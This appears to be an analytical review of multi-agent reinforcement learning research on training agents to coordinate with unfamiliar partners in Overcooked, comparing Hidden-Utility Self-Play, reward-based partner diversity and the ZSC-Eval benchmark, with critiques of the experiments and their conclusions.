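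The lemma is also trivial without the entropy bonus, which appears in the proof but not in the definition of the game. If the hidden reward is 0 everywhere, every partner policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. Any π_w, together with the helper's best response to it, is then an equilibrium. The theorem could be proved the same way, by giving each grid policy a different constant reward and defining π̃_w to look up the policy assigned to each constant. The rewards would then only label the policies, and training a partner on one of them would not favor the policy it labels.

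With the bonus, the lemma has a problem with actions that a person never takes. Ruling out an action completely requires an infinite penalty, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, but the appendix assumes that rewards are bounded. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise notes that an entropy bonus forces the optimal policy to give every action some probability. This is mostly a technicality, since reducing an action's probability to one in a million takes a penalty of only about 14α relative to an action that the partner takes almost every time. The theorem still holds, because the grid can give every action a probability of at least 1/K.

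More seriously, the lemma covers only people who are what Yu and colleagues call "non-adaptive and consistent". Suppose a person starts out making onion soup, notices that the agent keeps taking the onions, and switches to tomatoes. The kitchen may look exactly the same before and after the switch, but the person now acts differently. A policy that depends only on the current state can't represent that change. Adding the game's history to the state would solve the problem in theory, but the biased partners in Hidden-Utility Self-Play have no memory.

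Finally, the theorem doesn't apply to the event weights, because the lemma's reward can have a separate value for every action in every state of the kitchen, while a draw of event weights in Distant Tomato consists of eleven numbers for the whole game.

### A taste or a mistake?

A reward that reproduces someone's behaviour may have little to do with what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's skill and errors. A pair (p, R) explains an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that any reward function can explain any policy, given a suitable planner. They prove it by choosing a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

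A person who keeps cooking tomatoes in Distant Tomato therefore has many possible explanations:

| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| To cook tomatoes | Well |
| To score points | Well, except for underestimating the walk |
| Nothing in particular | Fetches tomatoes regardless |
| To avoid tomatoes | Always picks the worst available action |

The last two explanations are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule them out. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes almost no extra description, so a theory in which someone wants the opposite of what they seem to want is about as simple as the sensible theory. They also argue that absurd explanations are often simpler, because a realistic account of human error needs a lot of detail. That part of the argument is mostly qualitative, and any measure of simplicity depends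 on the language used to write the explanation. They still make a convincing case that telling tastes from mistakes requires assumptions about people that their behaviour alone can't provide.

One of their absurd explanations pairs a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The lemma's simplest reward, α log π_w(a | s), is a softer version of that reward. Finding a hidden reward that fits a person's behavior is therefore no evidence that the person has the preference it represents.

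Knowing a person's bias can make their preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a dangerous hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person walks away whichever reward is larger, but an optimist risks it and heads for the larger one, which shows which reward they prefer.

None of this necessarily matters if the adaptive agent only has to predict its partner, because the agent's score depends on what the partner does, and all four explanations in the table predict the same trips to the tomatoes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly, and the preferences are still uncertain.

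*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows that a model can predict what players do without learning what they prefer. The experiment simulated twelve kinds of player moving around small grids with rewards on seven squares. Some planned well, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious. Neural networks watched the players and tried to learn both their rewards and how they planned. Networks that were first trained to imitate an optimal planner learned the rewards well enough to earn 86% of the available reward on average. Networks without that initial training earned 2.6%.

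However, the networks without the starting point were the best at predicting players' moves in new grids, where the rewards stayed the same but the walls had moved. They predicted 72% of an optimal player's moves, compared with 64% for the networks that had learned the rewards properly. Oddly, the same 2.6% appears for all twelve kinds of player, so the exact number may be unreliable. But another version, which alternated between training the planner and the rewards, shows a similar pattern. Without the optimal start, it earned slightly less than zero from the rewards it inferred, but it predicted an optimal player's moves just as well as it did with that start.

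The difference between a taste and a mistake matters when circumstances change. Suppose the agent leaves three onions on the counter next to a person who has been cooking tomatoes. Someone who wanted points but misjudged the walking distance will probably use the onions, while someone who dislikes onions will probably leave them. A training partner with a preference term in its reward behaves like the second person. The difference also matters when the designer wants the agent to satisfy its partner's wishes as well as raise the score, because the agent should then accommodate a taste but perhaps correct a mistake.

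### What event weights leave out

Event weights cannot represent an attitude to risk. Let N_k be the number of times event k happens in a game. Ignoring discounting, the partner's expected reward is

E[Σ w_k N_k] = Σ w_k E[N_k],

so only the average number of each event matters. Suppose one way of playing always delivers 10 soups, and another delivers 20 or none with equal probability. The other events, such as taking onions, rise and fall in proportion. Both ways average 10 deliveries, so they tie under every possible set of weights.

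A risk-averse person prefers delivering 10 soups for certain to an even chance of delivering 20 or none. Economists often represent this with a value that grows more slowly as the total rises, such as the square root of the number of soups delivered. The certain 10 is then worth √10, or about 3.2, and the gamble is worth half of √20, or about 2.2. The person would still choose the certain 10 if the gamble offered 30 soups or none.

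Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that the problem isn't limited to event weights. If an agent maximises the expected sum of rewards that depend only on the current state and action, no choice of rewards can reproduce risk-averse preferences over the total. For example, a person whose utility is the square root of the number of deliveries gains 1 from the first delivery and only 0.16 from the tenth, but a reward of this kind can't reflect that difference unless the state includes a count of deliveries so far.

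This result is consistent with the lemma, which needs only a reward that makes one particular policy optimal. Skalse and Abate ask for a reward that ranks every policy as the person would. They point out that finding a reward for a single policy is easy, at least if the policy never randomises. So a reward could still produce the cautious person's behaviour in one kitchen, for example by penalising each risky action directly, but it would not show what the person would do in a kitchen with different odds.

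In Overcooked, most of the risk comes from the other cook. In the Counter Circuit layout, a cautious player might carry onions all the way round the middle counter rather than pass them over it, in case the other cook leaves them there. Yu and colleagues' weights can't penalise passing directly, because none of the events they apply to covers putting things on a counter.

Event weights do a little better with short-sightedness. A partner that earns points for putting onions in pots and nothing for deliveries will look like someone who doesn't think ahead. But a short-sighted person's choices also depend on distance. They might deliver a finished soup two steps away and ignore one across the room. A lower discount factor would be a more suitable way to create that partner.

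A low discount factor can't produce every kind of impatience. Shah and colleagues describe people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. A partner that maximises an ordinary discounted sum of rewards never reverses its choice in this way.

Event weights also miss habits, such as always walking clockwise round the ring, and have trouble representing slips. Someone who presses the wrong button 5% of the time doesn't prefer to do so, and training under any fixed set of weights tends to remove such mistakes. The half-trained checkpoints in the pool add some clumsy partners, but a network that hasn't finished learning probably doesn't make the same mistakes as a tired or distracted person.

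Simulating physical limits is a more direct way to produce human errors. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) trained agents to land a spacecraft with a partner, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The simulated partners take 80 to 110 milliseconds on average to process what they see and another 60 to 80 to act. They then pause before their next move, and miss small changes in speed and tilt. The delays and the limits on what a partner can notice differ across the 45 training partners.

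Simmons and colleagues chose these limits partly because they think preference terms build in the designer's assumptions and make agents play artificially. Reaction times are also easier to measure than hidden preferences. In early tests with unfamiliar simulated partners, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained with the strongest competing methods, but the planned study with people has not yet been done. Since every partner has the same goal, this method would not produce a tomato cook either. It makes more sense as an addition to preference terms than as a replacement.

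### Modelling partners who avoid risk

A designer can also model risk aversion explicitly. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, compared two models that a robot could use to predict a person. The noisily rational model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(θR), where R is its expected reward and θ controls how reliably the person picks the best option. The risk-aware model replaces R with a value from Cumulative Prospect Theory, a theory of how people choose between gambles. It changes the rewards and the probabilities:

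- A gain of x has the value xᵃ, and a loss of x has the value −λxᵇ. With exponents below 1, each extra point matters less than the one before. With λ above 1, losses matter more than gains.
- A probability p becomes pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c) for gains, with a similar formula for losses. With c below 1, people give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones.

Kwon and colleagues first asked 30 people online to imagine driving towards a yellow traffic light. Running a red light would cost $500, but stopping would make them late returning a rental car, which also carried a fine. Most people chose to stop when the light had a 95% chance of turning red, and most also stopped when the chance was 5%, even though driving on then had the better expected result. The participants seemed to understand the choices, because they picked the better option 93% of the time when the difference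 was large.

In another experiment, people built a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Most of the 50 people surveyed online chose the stable tower. The noisily rational model cannot predict this majority, because it always gives the option with the higher expected reward at least a 50% chance. The risk-aware model can predict it, because if a is 0.5 and probabilities are not distorted, the stable tower is worth 4.5 and the unstable one 2.0.

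The risk-aware model fitted the choices much better in both studies, but this alone is weak evidence because the model has more adjustable parameters, and Kwon and colleagues measured the fit on the same choices they had used to set them. The laboratory test, in which ten people built towers with the real robot, was more useful. The participants chose the stable tower in 75% of the recorded trials. When the robot used the noisily rational model, it often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the risk-aware model, the pairs finished sooner and the robot arm travelled a shorter distance. People also rated that robot as more efficient, although their overall preference for it fell just short of statistical significance. With only ten participants, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

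A preference term could have predicted the same choices. Adding 2 points for building the stable tower raises its value to 22, above the 21 for the unstable one. The two explanations predict different choices when the odds change. If the unstable tower stood 40% of the time, it would be worth 42 points on average, and a person with the 2-point preference would build it. The risk-averse person with a = 0.5 would still choose the stable tower, because its expected utility would be 4.5, compared with 4.1 for the unstable one.

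The risk-aware model also needs more information than a preference term does, because the robot has to know the probabilities and rewards the person faces. In Overcooked, these probabilities would include the chance that the other cook picks up an onion from the counter, and that chance changes as the adaptive agent learns. The studies with people involved single decisions. Kwon and colleagues tried longer sequences only in a separate grid-world experiment, where the risk-aware model again predicted people's actions better.

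## Simulation experiments with human models and scripted partners

Yu and colleagues tested their adaptive agent with two kinds of simulated partner: human proxies that Carroll and colleagues trained on recorded games, and short hand-written scripts that each pursue one strong preference.

The experiments compared Hidden-Utility Self-Play with three baselines: Fictitious Co-Play, the maximum-entropy method and trajectory diversity. All four methods used a pool of 36 partners and five random seeds. Each baseline's pool came from 12 policies, each saved at the start, middle and end of training. The comparison with the maximum-entropy method is the cleanest, because Hidden-Utility Self-Play keeps half of that method's pool and replaces the other half with biased partners.

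### Small gains with human proxies

The proxies can play only in onion kitchens, so this test covers three layouts. The table shows the average score per game, with a separate column for each of the two cooks the agent can control.

| Method | Asymmetric Advantages, 1st cook | 2nd cook | Coordination Ring, 1st cook | 2nd cook | Counter Circuit, 1st cook | 2nd cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 282.8 | 203.8 | 161.3 | 161.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
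| Maximum entropy | 291.7 | 203.4 | 161.8 | 164.2 | 108.8 | 111.1 |
| Trajectory diversity | 289.3 | 194.2 | 150.8 | 142.1 | 60.1 | 53.7 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 300.3 | 217.1 | 160.0 | 160.6 | 107.4 | 106.6 |

Hidden-Utility Self-Play leads only in Asymmetric Advantages, by 9 points as the first cook and 13 as the second. Each lead is less than the score for one soup. The maximum-entropy method scores slightly higher in the other two kitchens.

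Even that lead depends partly on how Yu and colleagues set up the competing methods. They dropped the maximum-entropy method's extra practice with difficult partners because it didn't help overall. With that practice restored, the method scores 284.6 as the first cook in Asymmetric Advantages and 218.8 as the second, just above Hidden-Utility Self-Play's score as the second cook. With a pool of 72 partners instead, it scores 298.2 as the first cook and 207.8 as the second. Neither version matches Hidden-Utility Self-Play in both positions, so Hidden-Utility Self-Play probably still has a small advantage.

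Training details affected scores much more than preference terms did. In Asymmetric Advantages, the best previously published scores with these proxies were 141.1 and 84.6. Yu and colleagues' version of Fictitious Co-Play at least doubled both without preference terms.

### Larger gains with scripts

The scripts come in four types. "Placement" scripts keep putting one ingredient in the pots. "Placement and delivery" scripts do that half the time and try to deliver soup the other half. "Everywhere" scripts keep putting onions or dishes on the counters, and one script for Counter Circuit puts onions only on the middle counter. When a script can't carry out its next action, for example because every pot is full, it walks to a random empty tile.

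The table compares Hidden-Utility Self-Play with whichever rival did best with each script, averaging over the two cooks.

| Kitchen | Script | Best rival | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Onion placement | 334.8 | 376.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Onion placement and delivery | 298.5 | 300.1 |
| Coordination Ring | Onions everywhere | 124.0 | 121.2 |
| Coordination Ring | Dishes everywhere | 107.3 | 115.4 |
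| Counter Circuit | Onions everywhere | 88.9 | 107.5 |
| Counter Circuit | Dishes everywhere | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Counter Circuit | Onions to the middle counter | 111.4 | 148.2 |
| Distant Tomato | Tomato placement | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato | Tomato placement and delivery | 180.4 | 234.6 |
| Many Orders | Tomato placement | 282.6 | 317.8 |
| Many Orders | Tomato placement and delivery | 329.1 | 324.5 |

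Hidden-Utility Self-Play leads by more than 5 points with eight of the eleven scripts. With the other three, the difference is within 5 points, which Yu and colleagues count as a tie.

The gap between Hidden-Utility Self-Play and the other methods is by far the largest with the tomato placement script in Distant Tomato. Hidden-Utility Self-Play scores 277.9, or about 14 soups, and its agent delivers them all because the script never delivers any. The other methods' agents deliver about one soup per game. In example games on Yu and colleagues' project page, Fictitious Co-Play and the maximum-entropy method score 0, trajectory diversity scores 20 and Hidden-Utility Self-Play scores 300.

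That gap shrinks when the script spends half its time trying to deliver soup. The other methods then score between 165 and 180, and Hidden-Utility Self-Play drops to 235, which is 1.3 times the best of their scores, compared with twelve times before. Because this script spends less time on tomatoes, it probably leaves fewer half-filled tomato pots for the other methods' agents to spoil. It can also take finished soup out of the pots, so they don't stay blocked.

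### Why the two tests disagree

The proxies come from onion-only kitchens, so they can't reproduce a preference for tomatoes. They also seem to miss some of the variety in how people play with onions. Yu and colleagues compared recorded human games with proxy games, using each player's share of the ingredients put in pots and of the deliveries. The proxy games covered only part of the human range.

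Imitation tends to produce this kind of narrowing. Suppose half the players in the recordings always fetch onions and the other half always fetch dishes. A model that predicts the next action from the current state may learn to fetch both equally often, although none of the players did that. An agent can therefore score well with the proxy without learning to handle a partner who has a strong preference.

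Yu and colleagues blame the proxies' limited range for the small gains. That is plausible, but the gains may also be small because preference terms add little when the partner is an ordinary player who wants to make onion soup. The proxy test cannot distinguish these explanations.

The scripts have the opposite problem, because they adapt much less than most people do. A person who loves tomatoes would probably still fetch a dish when a soup was ready, and might switch to onions if the agent kept adding them. The tomato script does neither. It follows a fixed rule based on the current state, so it is the kind of non-adaptive partner that Yu and colleagues' theorem covers. Yu and colleagues later saw in their human study that real people do sometimes favour tomatoes, but the script probably exaggerates how much that matters.

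The scripts could also favour Hidden-Utility Self-Play if they resembled its training partners. To check this, Yu and colleagues used event counts from games with the trained agent to measure how far each script and biased partner was from the most similar other policy. Across kitchens, the average distance ranged from 0.72 to 1.90 for scripts and from 0.55 to 0.70 for biased partners. Distant Tomato had the highest average for both groups and the biggest difference between them.

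The event weights can directly express some of the scripts' preferences, even though the scripts are not copies of the training partners. Putting a tomato in a pot has a random weight, so the pool may well include partners with a milder version of the tomato script's preference. The scripts that put things on counters are a stricter test, because none of the weights covers that event. With those five scripts, Hidden-Utility Self-Play scores between 3 points below and 37 points above the best rival. The three largest gains are all in Counter Circuit and are worth about one or two soups each. These results are better evidence than the tomato result that the agent can cope with preferences its designers didn't anticipate.

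### Choosing the partner pool

Yu and colleagues also changed the partner pool and tested the agents trained with it alongside the human proxies. The table shows scores averaged over the two cooks and includes the maximum-entropy method as a pool with no biased partners.

| Partners in the pool | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 trained on the task reward (maximum entropy) | 248 | 163 | 110 |
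| 18 trained on the task reward, 18 filtered biased partners | 259 | 160 | 107 |
| 36 unfiltered biased partners | 264 | 158 | 97 |
| 18 trained on the task reward, 36 unfiltered biased partners | 260 | 139 | 84 |

Yu and colleagues recommend filtering the biased partners and adding some partners trained on the task reward. They say the results in the last row are poor because near-duplicate partners make the agent generalise worse.

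The third row makes that explanation doubtful. Its pool contains just the 36 unfiltered partners, so near-duplicates should make up an even larger share of it. Yet the agent trained with it scores 19 points higher in Coordination Ring and 13 points higher in Counter Circuit than the agent trained with the pool in the last row. Adding partners trained on the task reward to an unfiltered pool seems to have made the agent worse, the opposite of what the recommendation implies.

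One possible reason is that the larger pool spreads the same amount of training over 54 partners instead of 36, so the agent gets a third less practice with each. Chance differences between training runs may also have contributed. Filtering is still sensible because it takes little extra work once the partners exist, and the filtered pool did well in all three kitchens. The case for filling half the pool with partners trained on the task reward is weaker, because the version without them also skipped the filter.

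All these comparisons use proxies that aim to make onion soup. A designer who relied only on these comparisons might leave out biased partners, since the first row is the best in two of the three kitchens. Finding the right mix for people with strong tastes would require repeating the comparison with scripted partners or people.

Yu and colleagues chose a pool of 36 partners after testing pools of 72 for the three rival methods. Doubling the pool did not consistently improve scores, with changes ranging from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 10. They did not report the same test for Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which might benefit more from a larger pool because 36 draws cover few of the possible weight combinations in the tomato kitchens.

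The number of games running in parallel had a clearer effect. With 50 or 100 games at once, training became unstable and broke down in three of the five kitchens, so Yu and colleagues used 300. They think biased partners behave so differently from one another that small batches train the agent inconsistently. If each game draws its partner at random from a pool of 36, a batch of 50 games will leave out about a quarter of the partners, while a batch of 300 will rarely leave out any. A designer who adds biased partners should probably try a larger batch before concluding that the partners don't help.

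Spreading the weights evenly may also be better than drawing each one independently. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, tested agents with partners that all earned the same reward for deliveries but had different shaping rewards. The shaping weights ranged from 0 to 10 and covered six features, such as picking up a dish or standing near a pot. This is mathematically the same as adding a preference term to the task reward, though Powell and colleagues call it shaping.

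For each of ten sets of weights, they trained a group of partners and a best response using trajectory diversity. The ten best responses then voted on every move. The table shows scores from deliveries alone in three Overcooked kitchens.

| Agent | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten voters, weights spread evenly | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ten voters, weights drawn at random | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
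| Ten voters, same weights for all | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |
| Trajectory diversity | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |

To spread the weights evenly, Powell and colleagues divided the range of each weight into ten equal bands and used each band once. This requires no more training than random draws and did better in all three kitchens, although some of the difference could come from a lucky choice of ten sets of weights.

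Comparing Hidden-Utility Self-Play with ten voting agents is unfair because much of the improvement comes from the voting. Hidden-Utility Self-Play had no clear advantage over a single trajectory-diversity agent. As in the proxy test, it had little chance to show an advantage with partners that tried to deliver soup.

### The tomato bonuses in Distant Tomato

In Distant Tomato, the shaping bonuses for helping with tomato soup never fell to zero. At the end of training, the adaptive agent still got 7.5 points for fetching and adding the third tomato, plus the 20 for delivering the soup.

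The other methods almost certainly used the same bonuses, since the appendix gives only one set for the final training in this kitchen. The bonuses alone therefore can't explain the gap between 277.9 and 23.3.

They probably didn't help the rivals much because the rivals' training partners cooked onions. A pot containing only tomatoes would rarely appear unless the agent started it. The agent loses 15 points for starting one and gets back 5 for a useful placement, and a partner that cooks onions could then spoil the soup.

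However, Hidden-Utility Self-Play might not have done so well without the bonuses. Its biased partners put tomatoes in pots, and the bonuses then rewarded the agent for finishing those soups. Yu and colleagues do not report a version with biased partners but no tomato bonuses, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

In Many Orders, the final training gave bonuses only for picking up dishes and soups, and these bonuses faded to zero. Hidden-Utility Self-Play still scored 35 points more than the best competing method when paired with the tomato placement script. Biased partners can evidently help without tomato bonuses, but this result doesn't show that they alone could produce a twelvefold gain in Distant Tomato.

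The bonuses also make it harder to tell what the agent learned about its partner. The agent could earn them by following a simple rule, such as "if a pot contains only tomatoes, fetch another", regardless of who put the tomatoes there. An agent that recognised a tomato lover might also start the next tomato soup itself, but the shaping penalises that by a net 10 points early in training and 5 at the end.

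### When agents learn to track their partners

An agent whose network has memory can track its partner, but it may have no incentive to do so in training. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) studies when agents learn to track their partners without a special network or a separate reward for it.

Recurrent agents trained in five small Overcooked kitchens with partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. For example, a partner might act on every second step when preparing food but only every ninth when serving. The agent couldn't observe these speeds directly, but it had an extra action that told the partner which job to do. Tracking the partner's speeds was useful because the best assignment depended on them.

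With partners it hadn't met in training, this agent did better than an agent without memory and an agent trained with only one partner. It also gave partners more of the work they were faster at.

To see what the agents remembered, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a partner's speeds from the agent's internal memory. The classifiers did no better than with random data at the start of a game, but became more accurate as the agent saw more of its partner.

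They were much less accurate for an agent that had trained with the full range of partners but couldn't assign jobs. Its memory contained even less information about partners' speeds than the memory of the agent trained with one partner. The test itself may explain part of the gap, because the partner switched jobs only halfway through and the agent couldn't observe both speeds before then. Still, the result suggests that training with varied partners is not enough for an agent to learn about them if that knowledge doesn't help it choose what to do.

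The agent's own speed also affected what it learned. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made the agent faster, it settled on a policy that ignored differences between partners, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn an effective policy.

In a second experiment, the partner changed halfway through a 600-step game from being faster at preparing food to being faster at serving. Soup production recovered after the change, and the agent began assigning the new partner mostly to serving.

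In a third experiment, the agent couldn't see its partner and observed only its own position, direction and held item. The partner made random moves at varying rates. Agents trained with varied partners made 9.4 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.1 for those without memory. Memory and varied training therefore helped, but the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the agent had learned how competent its partner was.

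For the first two experiments, Mon-Williams and colleagues kept only the best of five training runs per kitchen, so agents may learn to track partners less reliably than the results suggest. The partners in their study also differed in ability rather than preferences. In Yu and colleagues' kitchen, by contrast, a partner that prefers tomatoes won't switch to onions when told to, so the agent has to change its own behaviour.

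The same principle probably applies to both. As in the ten-round onion-and-tomato game, tracking a partner's preferences helps only if partners in the pool have different preferences and the agent can't tell what to do from the current state of the kitchen. When every pot is empty, for example, the agent has to remember what its partner did earlier.

Yu and colleagues say that a recurrent network worked better than a network without memory for the maximum-entropy method, but they don't report the same comparison for Hidden-Utility Self-Play. They also don't report testing what their agent remembers about its partner. A useful test would pair the agent with a partner that prefers onions and then with one that prefers tomatoes, and compare its choices when the pots are empty and the rest of the kitchen is the same.

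## Benchmarks that build test partners from reward terms, and rival ways to make partners

Human proxies cover too narrow a range of play to show how an agent copes with partners with strong preferences. Scripted partners adapt too little, and each must be written by hand. In their benchmark ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues train the test partners with preference terms in the reward, much as Hidden-Utility Self-Play trains its practice partners. They compare Hidden-Utility Self-Play with six other methods in nine Overcooked kitchens and a football game. The comparison may favour Hidden-Utility Self-Play, because it is the only one of the seven methods that practises with the kind of partner used in the test.

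### How ZSC-Eval builds a test

Wang and colleagues argue that a fresh set of self-play agents doesn't provide really unfamiliar test partners. They trained several pools with the maximum-entropy method, changing the random seeds, settings and network designs, and the pools still learned similar behaviour.

ZSC-Eval instead starts by drawing event weights at random. Each candidate partner has at most three non-zero event weights, each between -20 and 20, on top of the task reward. For example, taking an onion can lose a partner 20 points, earn it 10 or make no difference. The lists of weights allow 548 combinations, and Wang and colleagues train up to 194 candidates for a kitchen, about a third of that number. The settings also multiply the task reward by 0.1 or 1, so some partners get only a tenth of the usual reward for a soup.

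Each candidate trains with a helper that earns only the task reward. Wang and colleagues drop any candidate that can't complete a delivery with its helper. ZSC-Eval then keeps each remaining candidate's helper as an estimate of the best response to that candidate, and uses these estimates to choose the test partners.

Let θᵢ be a list of how often each type of event occurs, on average, in the play of the best response to partner i. The best-response diversity of a set S of partners is

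BR-Div(S) = det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ.

With two partners, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two lists span. Suppose there are only two types of event, putting an ingredient in a pot and delivering a soup, and the best responses to partners A, B and C have the counts (9, 1), (8, 2) and (1, 9). The diversity of A and B is (9 × 2 − 1 × 8)² = 100, and that of A and C is (9 × 9 − 1 × 1)² = 6,400. A and C make the better test because the help they need differs more.

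In a larger set, the determinant is a squared volume, and it shrinks towards zero when one best response is nearly a copy of another. The filter in Hidden-Utility Self-Play adds up differences between partners, so it can accept a near-copy of one partner if it is far from the others. The determinant avoids this problem, but it is exactly zero once the set has more partners than there are types of event, so it can't be used to choose a large set. Because there are too many possible sets to check them all, Wang and colleagues repeatedly sample sets with probability proportional to the determinant and keep the best one they find.

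Test partners are chosen by comparing their best responses because different partners can need the same help. A cook who hates picking up dishes and a cook who hates delivering soup behave differently, but both need a teammate who will serve. A test that included both would count one skill twice. In Coordination Ring, sets chosen this way had more diverse best responses than sets chosen by comparing the partners themselves. This is expected, since the method maximises that diversity. The partners it chose also used the counters more often, which is more informative.

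Wang and colleagues then add a less skilled version of each chosen partner, an earlier checkpoint with which the best response scores about half as much. The final test has 20 partners in most kitchens and 30 in two.

An agent's score with a partner is a fraction of what the best response earns with the same partner:

BR-Prox(π, π_w) = J(π, π_w) / J(BR(π_w), π_w).

If an agent earns 45 points with a partner when the best response earns 60, it scores 0.75. If it earns 150 with another partner when the best response earns 300, it scores 0.5. A plain average of the points would depend mostly on the second partner because that partner is more productive. The best responses are trained and may be imperfect, so an agent could in principle score above 1.

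Wang and colleagues combine the scores by dropping the top and bottom quarters and averaging the rest. This interquartile mean is less sensitive to chance, but it is an odd choice for a test of unusual partners. An agent could fail completely with up to a quarter of the partners without changing the combined score, and those might be the partners with the strongest preferences. Wang and colleagues do also recommend reporting the spread of scores.

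### How Hidden-Utility Self-Play scores

The comparison also includes Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE) and Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T). COLE keeps adding agents to its pool, training each new one to work with the partners that existing agents cooperate with badly. E3T needs no pool because its training partner mixes the agent's own policy with random moves.

Wang and colleagues tested most methods with pools of 12, 24 and 36 partners in each of the nine kitchens, which gives 27 rankings. The table shows their percentages as counts.

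| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th to 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 13 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Maximum entropy | 8 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Trajectory diversity | 2 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| COLE | 2 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| E3T | 1 | 4 | 0 | 22 |
| Self-play | 0 | 0 | 1 | 26 |

Hidden-Utility Self-Play comes first most often, but the maximum-entropy method finishes in the top two almost as often (18 times, compared with 19). The rankings don't show how large the differences are, and tests of three pool sizes in the same kitchen aren't independent.

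The methods perform similarly in some of the kitchens. Even plain self-play does well in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored highest with human proxies only in Asymmetric Advantages, and that small lead is less impressive in a kitchen where plain self-play does well.

The differences grow when the cooks have to share more space or choose between recipes. In the new Blocked Corridor kitchen, for instance, the only link between the two sides is a passage one cook wide. Wang and colleagues also made versions of three older kitchens in which several soups are on order. Larger pools clearly improved the scores only in these versions, which makes sense if a bigger pool helps mainly when there are more ways to divide or do the work.

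Wang and colleagues split the test partners at the median of their self-play scores and call the upper half experts. Agents trained by every method earn a smaller fraction of the best response's score with the experts, and larger training pools help less. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training pools contain too few skilled partners with different styles.

Their definition of an expert complicates that explanation. A partner that loses 20 points for each delivery may be excellent at everything else, yet score badly with a copy of itself because neither cook serves, and so count as a moderate partner. Being labeled an expert therefore depends partly on being able to do every job. Experts may be harder to work with because a good teammate has to coordinate with them at every stage, rather than just do the one job that a moderate partner like this avoids.

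The football test uses a short attacking drill in Google Research Football, a football simulator. Three attackers try to score against one defender and a goalkeeper. Partners can have reward weights on passing, receiving and shooting. The agent plays with various combinations of six test partners.

| Method | Fraction of best response's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory diversity | 0.81 | 0.75–0.89 |
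| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 0.80 | 0.72–0.88 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.78 | 0.72–0.85 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.78 | 0.71–0.85 |
| COLE | 0.75 | 0.69–0.84 |
| E3T | 0.66 | 0.59–0.74 |
| Self-play | 0.20 | 0.14–0.24 |

The interval for Hidden-Utility Self-Play overlaps with those of all the other methods except self-play. Computing limits restricted this test to three random seeds and pools of nine partners, so it could easily have missed a small advantage. The test does show that plain self-play falls far behind every method that varies the training partner, including E3T, which doesn't use a pool.

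### Testing on the kind of partner used in training

Hidden-Utility Self-Play trains its agent with partners whose rewards put random weights on events, and ZSC-Eval also trains its test partners on random event weights. An agent that has practised with partners that avoid onions should have an advantage when the test includes such partners, even if it would do no better with people.

In their appendix, Wang and colleagues describe the two ways of building partners as analogous. They say ZSC-Eval differs in selecting partners by their best responses and in limiting the rewards to keep the partners' behaviour reasonable.

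Even with those limits, the training and test rewards overlap considerably. Under Yu and colleagues' lists, Hidden-Utility Self-Play can draw 216 rewards in an onion-only kitchen. Of these, 72 keep the full task reward and have no more than three non-zero event weights, so a third of the possible training rewards would satisfy ZSC-Eval's rules, not counting its check on deliveries. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier work for generating training and test partners by the same method, but a weaker form of that criticism applies to their own comparison.

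The size of the advantage is hard to judge, but it doesn't seem overwhelming. Hidden-Utility Self-Play has no clear lead in football, where the test partners also have event weights. In Overcooked, the maximum-entropy method reaches the top two almost as often as Hidden-Utility Self-Play, without practising with any such partners. Wang and colleagues also found that their rankings broadly agreed with results from games with people. Still, some of the 13 first places may come from training with partners like those in the test.

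A fairer test would hold back whole types of preference from training. For example, the training partners could have weights on ingredients and dishes, and the test partners could have weights on using the counters. This would be a small change to ZSC-Eval, which already counts items placed on counters but always gives them a weight of 0. The test could also include people, scripted partners and partners with slow reactions. Reporting each group separately, with its worst score, would show failures that an interquartile mean hides. Measuring how close each test partner is to the nearest training partner, as Yu and colleagues did for their scripts, would also help.

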